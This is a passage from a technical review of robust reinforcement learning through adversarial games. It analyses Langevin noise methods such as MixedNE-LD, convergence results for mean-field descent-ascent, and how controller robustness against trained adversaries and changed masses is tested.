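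The full sampling algorithm of Hsieh and colleagues stores several samples from every round and computes each new gradient against all the opponent's stored samples, so its total computation grows with the square of the number of rounds. To avoid this, they propose replacing each distribution with its mean, which they call a heuristic and which their convergence theorem doesn't cover. In *A mean-field analysis of two-player zero-sum games* (2020), Domingo-Enrich, Jelassi and colleagues instead keep many particles per player, and they prove convergence to an approximate equilibrium for a version with Langevin noise.

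The mean of a mixed strategy can lose the variation that the other player should respond to. Suppose a game has return θ²ω² − θω, both players choose numbers between −2 and 2, and the adversary plays ω = 1 or ω = −1 with equal probability. The controller's average return is θ², so it should choose θ = 2 or θ = −2, which gives an average return of 4. The mean of the adversary's strategy is ω = 0, against which every θ returns 0, so a controller that trains against the mean has no gradient to follow.

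### The MixedNE-LD algorithm

MixedNE-LD applies the version with means to the return of a controller and its adversary. It starts with random weights θ₁ and ω₁. In round t, it does the following:

1. Copy θₜ and ωₜ into two working networks, θ and ω, and into two running averages, θ̄ and ω̄.
2. Repeat Kₜ times:
   - θ ← θ + η∇h(θ, ωₜ) + √(2η) σₜξ
   - ω ← ω − η∇h(θₜ, ω) + √(2η) σₜξ′
   - θ̄ ← (1 − β)θ̄ + βθ, and the same for ω̄.
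3. Set θₜ₊₁ = (1 − β)θₜ + βθ̄, and the same for ωₜ₊₁.

During step 2, each working network learns against the opponent's weights from the start of the round. After the last round, the algorithm outputs θ and ω. Each part of the theory has a substitute that requires less computation.

| Sampling version of mirror descent | MixedNE-LD |
|---|---|
| Many samples per player | One working network per player |
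| Gradients against the opponent's distributions from all earlier rounds | Gradients against one running average of the opponent's weights |
| Fixed temperature and enough steps to sample properly | Decaying noise and 1 to 15 steps |
| A mixture of controllers as output | One averaged controller |

The last substitution gives up the mixture's guarantee, since averaged weights can behave unlike any of the networks that went into the average.

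The schedules in the robot experiments further weaken the link to sampling. The number of inner steps is (1 + 10⁻⁵)ᵗ, rounded down and capped at 15, and the noise level is σ₀(1 − 5 × 10⁻⁵)ᵗ. The second inner step appears after about 69,000 rounds, when the noise has fallen to 1/32 of its initial level. The number of inner steps reaches 15 after about 271,000 rounds, when the noise is little more than a millionth of its initial level.

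Each round therefore consists of a single step while the noise is substantial. With Kₜ = 1 and β = 0.9, as in these experiments, the averaging only multiplies the step by 0.81, so the algorithm is simultaneous gradient play with Gaussian noise in the weights. Later rounds have enough steps for sampling, but almost no noise.

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023) describe the method as a perturbation of the gradient that helps training leave poor solutions. Their own method randomizes the adversary's actions instead, so the adversary plays a single stochastic policy rather than a mixture of policies. The adversary samples actions from a Gibbs distribution, almost at random at first, and training lowers the temperature as the controller improves.

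### A game that traps gradient play

Kamalaruban and colleagues argue for noise with the small game

return = θ²ω² − θω, with θ and ω between −2 and 2.

The pair θ = 0, ω = 0 is an equilibrium with value 0, because the return is 0 whenever either player chooses 0. The gradient is also zero at every point on the curve θω = ½, but none of these points is an equilibrium. For example, at θ = 1, ω = ½ the return is −¼. The adversary is playing its best response, but θ = 1 is the worst possible choice against ω = ½, and the controller could raise the return to 2 by switching to θ = −2. The exploitability at this point is therefore 2.25.

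With very small steps, gradient play follows the equations

- θ changes at the rate ω(2θω − 1), and
- ω changes at the rate −θ(2θω − 1).

Multiplying the first rate by θ and the second by ω and adding gives zero, so θ² + ω² never changes. The players move on a circle around the equilibrium. Writing θ = r cos φ and ω = r sin φ, the angle φ changes at the rate

1 − r² sin 2φ.

If r is less than 1, this rate is always positive, and the players circle the equilibrium for ever without getting closer. If r is greater than 1, the rate falls to zero where sin 2φ = 1/r², which is where the circle meets the curve θω = ½, and the players stop there. (For r above 2 the circle leaves the square, and the players also slide along its edges.)

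Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that gradient play ends on the curve if it starts with θω > ½. This is correct, but play also ends there from many other starting points. For example, players who start at θ = 1.2, ω = 0, where θω = 0, get stuck near θ = 1.11, ω = 0.45. In summarizing the theorem, Kamalaruban and colleagues also say that gradient play converges to the equilibrium from other starting points. It doesn't, because its distance to the equilibrium stays constant.

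Finite steps change this, and the direction of the change depends on the method. If both players update simultaneously with step size η, each step multiplies r² by 1 + η²(1 − 2θω)², so gradient play that starts close to the equilibrium spirals outwards until it reaches the trap. The extra-gradient method, one of the paper's two baselines, takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and applies them from the original position. It converges when it starts close to the equilibrium, and with η = 0.1, the step size in the paper's experiments, it halves the distance about every 140 steps. The theorem doesn't capture this difference because it analyses both methods in the limit of infinitely small steps, where they behave identically.

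The paper also considers Newton's method, which uses second derivatives to set the size of each step. In this game it keeps the product θω constant, so it can't reach the equilibrium from a starting point where the product isn't zero.

### The game has more mixed equilibria than the paper lists

The paper states that the pure and mixed equilibria of this game are the same single point. This is wrong. Suppose the controller draws θ from any distribution with mean zero. Its average return against ω is

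E[θ²]ω² − E[θ]ω = E[θ²]ω²,

which the adversary minimises with ω = 0. Against ω = 0 every θ returns 0, so the controller can't gain by deviating either. Any mean-zero distribution over θ, paired with ω = 0, is therefore a mixed equilibrium.

All of these equilibria have value 0, but some are better for the controller than others. A coin toss between θ = 2 and θ = −2 earns 4ω² on average, which is never negative and is positive whenever the adversary makes a mistake. Always playing θ = 0 earns nothing from such mistakes.

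Kamalaruban and colleagues don't use this advantage and claim only "a stabler training algorithm, rather than a better solution concept". Their algorithm couldn't produce the coin toss anyway, because it outputs a single value of θ.

### What noise does at the trap

The positive half of their theorem concerns two noisy steps from a point on the curve, with one inner step per round, no averaging, and σ = 1. The first step is pure noise, because the gradient is zero. The second combines a gradient step with more noise. The expected product after both is

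E[θ₃ω₃] = θ₁ω₁ − 4η²(η(θ₁² + ω₁²) + 14η²).

The formula is correct, and the product does fall, from 0.5 to about 0.489 on average when starting at θ = 1, ω = ½ with η = 0.1.

The paper describes this as a decrease in the expected distance to the equilibrium, but θω isn't a distance, and the expected squared distance θ² + ω² increases. The gradient step moves the players at right angles to the line from the equilibrium, which can only take them further away, and the noise adds 4ησ² per step. In the example, the expected squared distance rises from 1.25 to more than 2.05 in two steps. The same calculation applies at every point of the game, so with a single inner step the expected distance keeps growing until the bounds on θ and ω interfere. The theorem also covers only two steps and doesn't imply that the algorithm converges.

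In the paper's simulations, MixedNE-LD nevertheless leaves the trap and approaches the equilibrium. Those runs used 50 inner steps per round and a noise level of 0.01, and the inner steps explain the escape better than the noise does. Near θ = 1, ω = ½, ordinary gradient play with η = 0.1 reduces a small deviation of θω from ½ by about 15% per step, because the adversary follows the controller. When the adversary's weights are frozen for 50 steps, the controller can move away from its worst point before the adversary responds. With the paper's value of β = 0.5, the deviation then grows more than fivefold per round, even without noise. Noise is needed only to create the first deviation. Gradient play with the same 50 inner steps and a slightly displaced start would escape too, but the paper's baselines took one step at a time.

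The robot experiments used a third combination, with one inner step while there was noise and more only after it had faded. Neither the theorem nor the simulations cover this combination. The NeurIPS reviewers of Kamalaruban and colleagues' paper disagreed about whether the effect in the small games also explained the robot results, and one judged the games too stylised to represent reinforcement learning.

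### Results on eight simulated tasks

Kamalaruban and colleagues trained controllers in the blended game of Tessler and colleagues, where the adversary supplies a tenth of each motor command. Both players were deterministic policies trained with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). This algorithm trains a second network, the critic, to predict returns, and adjusts the policy to raise the predicted return. The baselines were the gradient method of Tessler and colleagues and an extra-gradient version of Adam, a common optimiser.

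The eight tasks were Walker, Hopper, Half-Cheetah, Ant, Swimmer, Humanoid, Reacher (an arm that moves its tip to a target) and the inverted pendulum. Each method trained for 0.5 million simulator steps with five random seeds, at the standard masses and frictions. The experimenters then tested the controllers at masses and frictions not used in training, mostly without an adversary.

MixedNE-LD generally kept more of its reward than either baseline as the masses and frictions changed. It also did well on the inverted pendulum, where the method of Tessler and colleagues had failed. However, one reviewer of the paper by Kamalaruban and colleagues pointed to experiments in which MixedNE-LD seemed to do worse. When the experimenters replaced DDPG with TD3, a later version that uses two critics to avoid overestimating returns, all the methods scored higher and, according to several reviewers, MixedNE-LD's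 lead shrank considerably. The better critics may have fixed some of the problems that the noise had fixed with DDPG.

The researchers also tried a simpler policy gradient method on a one-dimensional task, in which a random move replaces the chosen one with probability ρ. They trained at ρ = 0.2 and tested at values from 0 to 0.4. The Langevin version again did best.

None of these tests used a new adversary trained against the finished controller, so they don't measure exploitability. The paper also doesn't report whether the baselines cycled, so the robot results can't show that noise reduced cycling, although more stable training is the benefit the paper claims.

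### Tuning and computation

The experimenters tuned the exploration settings separately for each method and task. For the baselines they tried six levels of action noise, which perturbs the motor commands while the program collects data. For MixedNE-LD they combined the same six levels with four starting values of σ, for 24 settings in all. They reported the best setting for each method.

Trying more settings makes a high score by chance more likely. If all the settings were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the best of 24 would average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of six about 1.3. If the same runs were used both to choose the setting and to report the score, MixedNE-LD would gain about 0.7 standard deviations from the larger search alone. With only five seeds per setting, that could explain a modest lead, but probably not a large one across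 many tasks.

The chosen settings also raise doubts about how much the noise contributed. On Walker and Half-Cheetah, the search picked the highest starting level, σ₀ = 10⁻², which is large enough for the noise to matter. On Swimmer it picked the lowest, 10⁻⁵. The optimiser scales each weight's gradient step to about 10⁻⁴. Swimmer's initial noise is about 1/700 of that step for gradients with a typical size of 1, and about 1/70 for gradients a hundred times smaller. Any lead on Swimmer must therefore come mostly from something other than the noise.

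One possible explanation is additional training. Each inner step of MixedNE-LD draws a new batch of stored data and updates the critic and both policies, whereas the baselines make one such update per round. If the program runs one round per simulator step, the same 0.5 million steps of simulated experience give the baselines 0.5 million updates and MixedNE-LD about 4.7 million. More updates don't always help in reinforcement learning, so the additional training could have helped or hurt MixedNE-LD. Running the baselines with the same number of updates would show whether it explains the difference.

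### Noise without an adversary

Kamalaruban and colleagues also ran the method with the adversary's share of the motor command set to zero and one inner step per round. This removes the game, leaving ordinary DDPG with noise in the controller's weight updates, and gives all the methods the same amount of computation. When masses and frictions changed, the noisy controllers matched or outperformed the baselines, including those trained against an adversary. Kamalaruban and colleagues recommend this version in practice because it needs much less computation than the full method.

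The result is useful to engineers, but it weakens the case for the mixed equilibrium. If noise alone produces most of the robustness, adversaries may contribute little to the gains in the two-player experiments.

Noise could plausibly help even without an adversary. Langevin steps at a fixed temperature τ then sample controllers with density proportional to exp(J(θ)/τ), where J is the ordinary expected return, so the probability of a peak depends on its width as well as its height. Suppose J has a narrow peak of height 10 and width 0.01, and a broad one of height 9 and width 1. At τ = 1 the broad peak receives about 37 times as much probability as the narrow one, while at τ = 0.1 the narrow peak receives about 220 times as much as the broad one. Noise at a moderate temperature thus favours controllers that still work when their weights change slightly. Such controllers may also tolerate a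 slightly heavier leg, though nothing guarantees it.

Noise may also simply make learning more effective. In a 2019 workshop paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Langevin Dynamics*, Kamalaruban, Tekin and colleagues presented the same kind of noise as a way to explore, without mentioning robustness. They added it to TD3 on six of the robot tasks and trained for 2 million steps with five seeds. Combined with a little action or parameter noise, the Langevin noise did as well as or better than standard exploration methods on every task. On Ant, the standard methods made no progress, possibly because the networks were small. A controller that has learned to walk better will usually also score higher with a heavier torso, even if the extra weight reduces its reward by just as large a percentage.

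The tuning in the workshop paper was even less balanced, with 42 settings for the combined methods and seven for each standard one. But the experimenters also looked for one setting per method that worked well on all six tasks, which leaves less room for luck than choosing a separate setting for each task.

The meta-reviewer of Kamalaruban and colleagues' paper asked for experiments that separate the effect of the adversary from the effect of noise in the weights, and suggested comparisons with random policies trained by strong standard algorithms and with methods that explore by perturbing the weights. The paper includes one comparison of the first type, with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that rewards random actions and trains without an adversary. The TD3 version of MixedNE-LD did better on every task except Walker. Since that version had both an adversary and noisy weights, the comparison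 doesn't separate their effects.

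## Whether Langevin descent-ascent converges

MixedNE-LD keeps one working network per player, so the convergence theory behind it doesn't apply to it. Mathematicians have studied a method closer to that theory, in which each player keeps a large population of networks and every network takes noisy gradient steps against the whole opposing population. Nobody knew until 2026 whether the two populations always converge to an equilibrium. They don't always, but they do if they start close enough to it, and some changes to the method make them converge from any start.

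### Two clouds of particles

Give each player N weight vectors, called particles: θ₁, …, θₙ for the controller and ω₁, …, ωₙ for the adversary, with n = N. At each step of size η,

- θᵢ ← θᵢ + (η/N) Σⱼ ∇h(θᵢ, ωⱼ) + √(2ητ) ξ
- ωᵢ ← ωᵢ − (η/N) Σⱼ ∇h(θⱼ, ωᵢ) + √(2ητ) ξ′

where each gradient is with respect to the weights that move, and ξ and ξ′ are fresh Gaussian noise. The temperature τ plays the role that σ² plays in MixedNE-LD. With one particle per player and τ = 0, this is ordinary simultaneous gradient play. With one controller, several adversaries and τ = 0, it is close to the uniformly sampled population of Vinitsky and colleagues.

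As N grows and the steps shrink, the randomness of the individual particles averages out, and the two clouds behave like smooth densities, p for the controller and q for the adversary. This limit is mean-field Langevin descent-ascent. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues proved that the particles stay close to it over any fixed length of time if N is large enough.

### What the noise adds to the game

The noise changes the game that the players are solving. Its equilibrium is the solution of

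max over p of min over q of E[h(θ, ω)] + τH(p) − τH(q),

where H(p) = −∫ p ln p is the entropy of p, which is larger for distributions that spread out more. Each player now gets a bonus for being unpredictable. The best response to q is the density proportional to exp(h(θ, q)/τ), and the adversary's best response to p is proportional to exp(−h(p, ω)/τ).

This game has exactly one equilibrium. The entropy term makes the objective strictly concave in p, so only one p is a best response to any given q. Suppose there were two equilibria, (p₁, q₁) and (p₂, q₂). Equilibrium strategies in a zero-sum game are interchangeable, so (p₁, q₂) would also be an equilibrium. Then p₁ and p₂ would both be best responses to q₂, so p₁ = p₂. The same argument shows that q₁ = q₂. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues proved existence and uniqueness for compact strategy sets and continuous returns. The unregularised game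 can have many equilibria, for example when the return is θ²ω² − θω, and the entropy term selects one.

The regularised equilibrium isn't an equilibrium of the original game. In the wind game, where the return is −(u + w)² and u and w both lie between −1 and 1, the two regularised equilibrium densities are proportional to exp(−u²/τ) and exp(w²/τ). As τ decreases, their exploitability in the original game falls roughly in proportion.

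| Temperature τ | Controller's worst-case return | Adversary's density at w = 1, relative to w = 0 | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.25 | 2.7 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | −1.05 | 22,000 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | −1.005 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 0.015 |

A low temperature therefore gives a better equilibrium, but it also makes a particle wait longer to cross from one wind direction to the other, by roughly the factor in the third column.

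The trade-off gets much worse with more weights. Lu (2022), in *Two-Scale Gradient Descent Ascent Dynamics Finds Mixed Nash Equilibria of Continuous Games*, sharpened a bound from Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, showing that for small τ the exploitability is at most slightly more than (d + 1)τ ln(1/τ), where d is the number of weights of the larger player. For a Hopper controller with 5,100 weights, this bound falls to 0.1 at a temperature of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. If two good policies are separated by a dip of 1 in the return, the waiting-time factor at that temperature has about 290,000 digits.

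### The open question

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that if the two densities converge, their limit is the regularised equilibrium. They don't prove that the densities converge, although they describe their result as global convergence to an approximate equilibrium.

Wang and Chizat (2024), in *Open problem*, asked whether Langevin descent-ascent converges for every smooth return and every temperature when both players move at the same speed. They also asked about convergence from starts close to equilibrium and about convergence rates.

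Two results suggested that Langevin descent-ascent might converge. If either player's density stays fixed, the other converges to its best response from any start, at a rate that doesn't depend on the fixed density. Convergence with both players moving was also already known at high temperature, but only for τ at least comparable to the steepest slope of the return. At such temperatures the players choose almost uniformly at random. For a single weight on a circle of length 1, with τ equal to that slope, the best value is at most e^½, or 1.65, times as likely as the worst.

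### A game in which the clouds circle for ever

The answer to the general question is no. Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien (2026), in *Oscillating solutions to the mean-field Langevin descent-ascent flow*, found a counterexample with one number per player. In the notation used here, with c for the strength of the coupling between the players, it is

return = cθω + θ²/2 − θ⁴/12 − ω²/2 + ω⁴/12.

Without the coupling, each player would have two equally good choices, √3 and −√3. With it, the controller wants θ to have the same sign as ω and the adversary wants the opposite. Under gradient play without noise,

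- θ changes at the rate cω + θ − θ³/3, and
- ω changes at the rate −cθ + ω − ω³/3.

The terms with c turn the pair around the origin. The remaining terms set the radius r, because r² changes at the rate

2r² − (2/3)(θ⁴ + ω⁴).

If c is large, the pair turns so quickly that we can replace θ⁴ + ω⁴ with its average around a circle, ¾r⁴. The rate becomes 2r² − r⁴/2, which is positive inside radius 2 and negative outside it, so gradient play settles into a nearly circular orbit of radius about 2, with a period of about 2π/c.

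One might expect the noise to break this up by spreading the particles until each player covers both of its good choices. At low temperature it doesn't. The coupling is linear in each player's choice, so a cloud affects its opponent only through its mean, and a narrow cloud moves almost like a single point. If m is the mean of the controller's cloud and v its variance, then for a narrow cloud v changes at a rate of about

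2(1 − m²)v + 2τ.

Over one lap of the orbit, m² averages 2, so the variance v shrinks at an average rate of 2v while the noise adds 2τ, and v settles near τ. Strong coupling helps by shortening each lap, which leaves the cloud little time to spread on the parts of the orbit where m² is below 1.

Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien prove that, if the coupling is strong enough and the temperature low enough, clouds that start narrow and close to the orbit stay close to it forever. The theorem gives no numerical thresholds, but the simulations suggest the conditions needn't be extreme. With 500 particles per player and c = 1.5, the clouds kept circling at τ = 0.25. At τ = 0.5 they spread into what looked like four clusters, one for each combination of the players' good choices, and stopped changing.

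Moving from single policies to distributions doesn't by itself remove cycling. On the orbit, each player's hundreds of policies are nearly identical and move together in response to the opponent. In the wind game, two adversaries fail in a similar way when they start too close together.

A controller taken from the orbit can be very exploitable. With c = 10 and almost no noise, the exploitability is about 67 when the pair passes θ = 0, ω = 2. Averaging over a whole lap reduces it to about 0.5, however large c is, because both averaged strategies have mean zero and the coupling cancels. The remaining exploitability comes from the part of each lap that the players spend away from √3 and −√3.

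The original counterexample lets θ and ω take any value, but Wang and Chizat had asked about a torus, where each coordinate wraps around like an angle. Seo, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Local exponential stability of mean-field Langevin descent—ascent and associated particle system* that a smooth periodic version of the same return settles the torus case too.

### Starting close to equilibrium

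Seo and colleagues proved that Langevin descent-ascent on a torus converges exponentially fast to the regularised equilibrium if its densities start close enough to that equilibrium, for any twice continuously differentiable return. They measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest root-mean-square distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.

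Close to the equilibrium, the entropy terms from the noise give the regularised objective curvature that the return lacks. The objective curves downwards for every small change in the controller's density and upwards for every small change in the adversary's, so the game there behaves like a concave-convex one, in which gradient play converges.

So the same game can have both a stable equilibrium and a stable cycle, and where training ends up depends on the starting distributions. How close they must be to the equilibrium for training to converge to it depends on the return, and the theorem gives no practical way to check this for a robot.

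Wang and Chizat (2026), in *Local convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics*, independently proved a related result. It requires a starting density whose ratio to the equilibrium density is close to 1, which rules out a finite set of particles, but it gives a more explicit rate of at least 2τ times the smaller of the two equilibrium densities' Poincaré constants. A Poincaré constant measures how quickly ordinary Langevin dynamics converges to a density, and it becomes exponentially small at low temperature if the density has several separate peaks. Guaranteed convergence is therefore slowest when the equilibrium mixes clearly different policies, the case that motivates using a population.

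In the wind game at τ = 0.1, an imbalance in the adversary's cloud corrects itself more slowly as it shrinks. If 80% of the cloud sits near w = 1 and the rest near −1, the controller's cloud centres on −0.6. A particle at 1 then has to climb only 0.16 in return to cross over, so the waiting-time factor is e^1.6, or about 5. When the split reaches 55% to 45%, the climb is 0.81 and the factor is about 3,300. The controller's worst-case return is then −1.26, compared with −1.05 at the equilibrium, so the slow final correction still matters somewhat.

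### How long a finite cloud stays near equilibrium

A computer can simulate only finitely many particles. Earlier bounds on the gap between N particles and the smooth densities had the form N^(−k)e^(Lt), for constants k and L, so they became useless after a time of order ln N. With k = ½ and L = 1, the bound reaches 1 at t = 4.6 for 10,000 particles and at only t = 6.9 for a million.

Seo and colleagues did much better for starts near the equilibrium. If D₀ is the expected initial distance, the expected distance at time t is at most

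C e^(−at) D₀ + C′N^(−k)

for all times up to e^(bN), with positive constants that don't depend on N. The first term is exponential convergence. The second is an error floor that only more particles can lower.

The time limit rarely matters in practice, since e^(bN) is enormous for large N. But an argument that only uses information near the equilibrium needs some limit, because Gaussian noise will eventually push a finite cloud of particles out of any neighbourhood of the equilibrium. If the game also has a stable cycle, nobody knows what share of the time the particles spend near it in the long run.

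### Changes that make the method converge from any start

One remedy is to let one player learn much faster than the other. In *Provably Convergent Quasistatic Dynamics for Mean-Field Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022), Ma and Ying studied the extreme case, where the fast player always plays its regularised best response. The slow player then climbs a concave objective, so it does not cycle.

Without entropy regularisation, the best wind in the wind game jumps from −1 to 1 as soon as the push passes 0. With τ = 0.1 and an average push of 0.01, the adversary is only about 1.5 times as likely to blow at full strength in one direction as in the other. Its response therefore changes smoothly, and the controller drifts back to 0.

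Lu extended the result to a finite speed ratio. The strategy sets must be tori or closed, positively curved surfaces (possibly of high dimension), and the return must be twice continuously differentiable, but it needn't be concave or convex. The two densities then converge exponentially fast from essentially any start if the ratio is large enough. The required ratio grows exponentially as the temperature falls. For a return and mixed second derivatives of size about 1, it is on the order of 2 million at τ = 0.1.

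The other main remedy keeps the players at the same speed and has each one respond to an average of the opponent's past distributions, much as in fictitious play. In the double-well game, each player's mean averages to zero over one cycle of the orbit, so responding to a long average removes the force that drives the rotation.

Kim, Yamamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetric Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics for Distributional Minimax Problems*, proved convergence for averages in which the past at time s has a weight proportional to a power of s. They also showed that the particle approximation stays accurate for all time. Their rate is algebraic, meaning that the error shrinks like a power of t. Lu and Monmarché (2025), in *Convergence of Time-Averaged Mean Field Gradient Descent Dynamics*, got an exponential rate on the torus by forgetting the past exponentially, at a rate ρ:

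change in the average q̂ = ρ(q − q̂).

The convergence theorem requires each player's average to change slowly enough for the other player to keep up. If the return and its mixed second derivatives are at most 1 in size, the theorem's explicit constants allow ρ up to 0.55 at τ = 1, and the error measure shrinks by about 13% per unit of time. At τ = 0.1, under the same assumption, they allow ρ only up to 9 × 10⁻¹³, and halving the error measure takes about 3 × 10¹² units of time. These are worst-case guarantees, and the method may well work with much faster averaging.

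Both remedies also work if the temperature falls slowly to zero, and the players then approach an equilibrium of the original game. Lu's paper and the one by Lu and Monmarché both bound exploitability by a constant times ln(ln t)/ln t. If the constant is 1, the bound takes about 3 × 10¹⁵ units of time to fall to 0.1.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues analysed a third method, which drops the noise and gives each particle a weight as well as a position. The weights follow mirror descent, so probability can move from a bad policy to a good one without passing through the policies between them. If the weights change fast enough relative to the positions, the time-averaged strategies reach any desired level of exploitability at a suitably chosen time. In tests on random polynomial games, where plain Langevin descent-ascent has no general guarantee, both it and the weighted method beat mirror descent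 with fixed positions when the dimension was high, and 50 particles did about as well as 100.

*On the Convergence of Min-Max Langevin Dynamics and Algorithm* (Cai, Mitra and colleagues, 2024) proves that the unmodified dynamics converge globally at an exponential rate if the return is strongly concave for the controller and strongly convex for the adversary. It also bounds the errors from using finitely many particles and finite steps. But such a game has a pure equilibrium, so the controller doesn't need a mixed strategy.

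### The distance to neural controllers

None of these theorems covers a robot controller trained by reinforcement learning. Most of them assume a smooth return on a compact space without edges, such as a torus. Networks with the common ReLU activation have kinks, and the return can change abruptly when the robot falls, unless noise in its actions smooths the change. The torus is a stranger assumption, since a weight that passes its upper limit would reappear at its lower one. It is mostly a mathematical convenience, though, and Lu and Monmarché expect most of their results to carry over to unbounded weights with a suitable penalty on large values.

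Dimension is a more serious obstacle. Besides affecting the temperature, it limits how well a finite cloud of particles can represent a density. In d dimensions, for d above 4, the Wasserstein distance between N random samples and the density they come from typically shrinks like N^(−1/d). With 5,100 weights, halving this distance takes 2^5100 times as many particles. This probably overstates the problem for training, because particles respond only to averages of the opponents' gradients, and the sampling error of an average shrinks like 1/√N in any dimension.

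The theorems also mostly assume exact gradients, whereas reinforcement learning estimates them from a batch of episodes. If the estimate for a weight has error variance s², a step of size η adds η²s² to that weight's variance, the same as raising the temperature by ηs²/2. With η = 0.001 and s = 10, the increase is 0.05, which could easily exceed the temperature the designer chose. The increase also differs from weight to weight, so the players no longer share a single entropy bonus. *Convergence of Mean-Field Langevin Stochastic Descent-Ascent for Distributional Minimax Optimization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a version with random gradient estimates and discrete steps reaches an error of ε in on the order of (1/ε) ln(1/ε) steps. The double-well game shows that no such result can hold for every smooth return and every start. Seo and colleagues note that guarantees of this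 kind often rely on convexity or similar structure.

Robot experiments use very few particles, such as three or ten adversaries against a single controller. A bound that holds up to time e^(bN) may guarantee very little at N = 3. Larger clouds take much more computation, because every particle needs its average gradient against the whole opposing cloud. With 500 particles on each side, each step has 250,000 pairings, and each pairing needs its own simulated episodes. Drawing a few random opponents for each particle reduces the computation but makes the gradient estimates noisier.

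## How resistance to new adversaries is tested, and what the comparisons show

No convergence theorem covers a neural controller trained by reinforcement learning, so the case for adversary populations in robotics depends on experiments. Most of these experiments measure the controller's return against an opponent or in a simulator that wasn't used in training. A controller can score well on either kind of test and still fail under some permitted disturbance.

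### Swapping opponents between training runs

In 2017 Lanctot and colleagues introduced a test for overfitting to an opponent, which they call joint policy correlation. They train the same pair of players several times with different random seeds, then pair every first player with every second player. If D is the average score of pairs that trained together and O is the average score of all other pairs, then

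proportional loss = (D − O)/D.

They applied it to grid games in which each player sees only part of the grid. In laser tag, hitting the opponent twice earns a point. In gathering, both players collect apples, and in pathfinding, each player earns a point once both have reached their destinations. The table compares players that learned independently, each treating the other as part of the environment, with players that trained against mixtures of policies in a parallel version of PSRO.

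| Game | Independent, trained together | Independent, swapped | Loss | Loss with PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.4 | 20.0 | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.2 | 5.7 | 71.7% | 15.0% |
| Gathering | 147.3 | 146.9 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Pathfinding | 108.7 | 106.3 | 2.2% | None |

(On a medium-sized laser tag map, the published losses of 62.5% and 8.2% don't match the published averages, which give 61% and 13%.)

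The swapped players' training differed only in the random seed, so the losses in laser tag are striking. There was almost no loss in gathering and pathfinding, presumably because players there have little need to respond to each other. A small loss can therefore also mean that the opponents barely matter, which in robust control would be a sign of weak adversaries.

The score in these games is the sum of both players' points, which is always zero in a zero-sum game. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore used the controller's return, and found that controllers trained with one adversary did badly against adversaries from other runs. This result is harder to interpret because, when adversaries are swapped between runs, an overfitted controller does worse but an overfitted adversary does less harm, and the two effects can cancel.

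In the wind game, where the return is −(u + w)², they cancel completely if training cycles. If many runs of alternating best responses stop at random points in the cycle, half of the pairs score 0 and half score −4, for an average of −2. After the swap, push and wind still point the same way half the time, so the average is still −2 and the test shows no loss. Yet for any one of these controllers, a new adversary could force a return of −4.

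### Attacking a frozen controller

In 2017, Pinto and colleagues used a more direct test, in which they froze the finished controller and trained a new adversary against it. As with any test that uses a learned opponent, the result is only an upper bound on the controller's worst-case score. A low score proves a weakness, but a high score is little evidence of robustness unless the search for an adversary was thorough.

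In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) tested controllers from six training methods against attackers that falsify what the controller observes. They trained the attackers with 432 different settings. The strongest 5% of settings against one controller had little overlap with the strongest 5% against another, so tuning an attacker on one method and reusing it on the others can make the others look more robust than they are. Their full test uses 2,328 attackers per controller, while earlier work typically used 30 to 200. If one setting in a hundred finds a weakness, 30 settings chosen at random miss it 74% of the time, and 432 miss it about 1% of the time.

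The results also depend on the type of attacker. One of the six methods, PA-ATLA, trains a controller in alternation with a single learned adversary. On Walker2d, its controller scored 4701 against attackers that learn directly which false observation to show, but 1624 against attackers that first learn to estimate the controller's future reward. For Advis, the method Andam and colleagues propose, the scores were 2155 and 3190. The ranking of the two methods therefore reverses between the two types of attacker, which an experimenter who used only one type would have missed.

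WocaR-RL, the rival that came closest to GRAD on several robots, had the sharpest drop in this test, from 5666 on an undisturbed HalfCheetah to −89 under the worst attack. But the version tested lacked a penalty, used in earlier work, that keeps the controller's actions similar when its observations change slightly. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) reports a worst score of 4397 with such a penalty added.

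A test with 2,328 attackers can still understate a weakness, depending on how the experimenter averages the results. Both papers report the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the results, so an attack that topples the robot in one episode out of five may hardly change the score. The full search takes about 1,382 CPU-hours for one method on one robot, which helps explain why population studies have used far fewer attackers.

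### Changing masses and frictions

Tests with altered masses and frictions take much less computation because they need no further training. They also resemble the problem engineers have in practice. But they don't measure how well a controller resists the adversaries in its own game.

On the Hopper, Pinto and colleagues' adversary pushes the foot, while their test changes the torso's mass. Extra mass acts like a force on the torso, where this adversary can't push. On HalfCheetah the adversary does push the torso, so the test is closer to training. A good result on the Hopper is evidence of transfer to a new kind of disturbance, but it may also just mean that the controller hops better overall.

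A method can score higher than another under a fixed set of conditions and still do worse in its worst case. In Leduc poker, which is small enough for a computer to calculate exploitability exactly, Lanctot and colleagues found that PSRO earned more than a learned form of fictitious play against fixed opponents but was more exploitable. A grid of masses and frictions is likewise a set of fixed opponents.

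### Does a single adversary help at all?

The value of a population depends partly on what a single adversary already achieves, and the studies disagree about that.

Pinto and colleagues used by far the largest sample, training 50 controllers per method on each task with TRPO. Training with an adversary raised the average return on HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Hopper and Walker2D when the robots were undisturbed. It also improved results against newly trained adversaries and under changed masses and frictions.

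The best Hopper controller scored 3590 when trained with an adversary and 3614 without one, and the best Swimmer controller scored 354 and 358. The higher averages on these two robots must therefore come from fewer bad runs, so the adversary seems to have helped ordinary learning succeed at least some of the time. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, the best controller also improved, by 7% and 8%.

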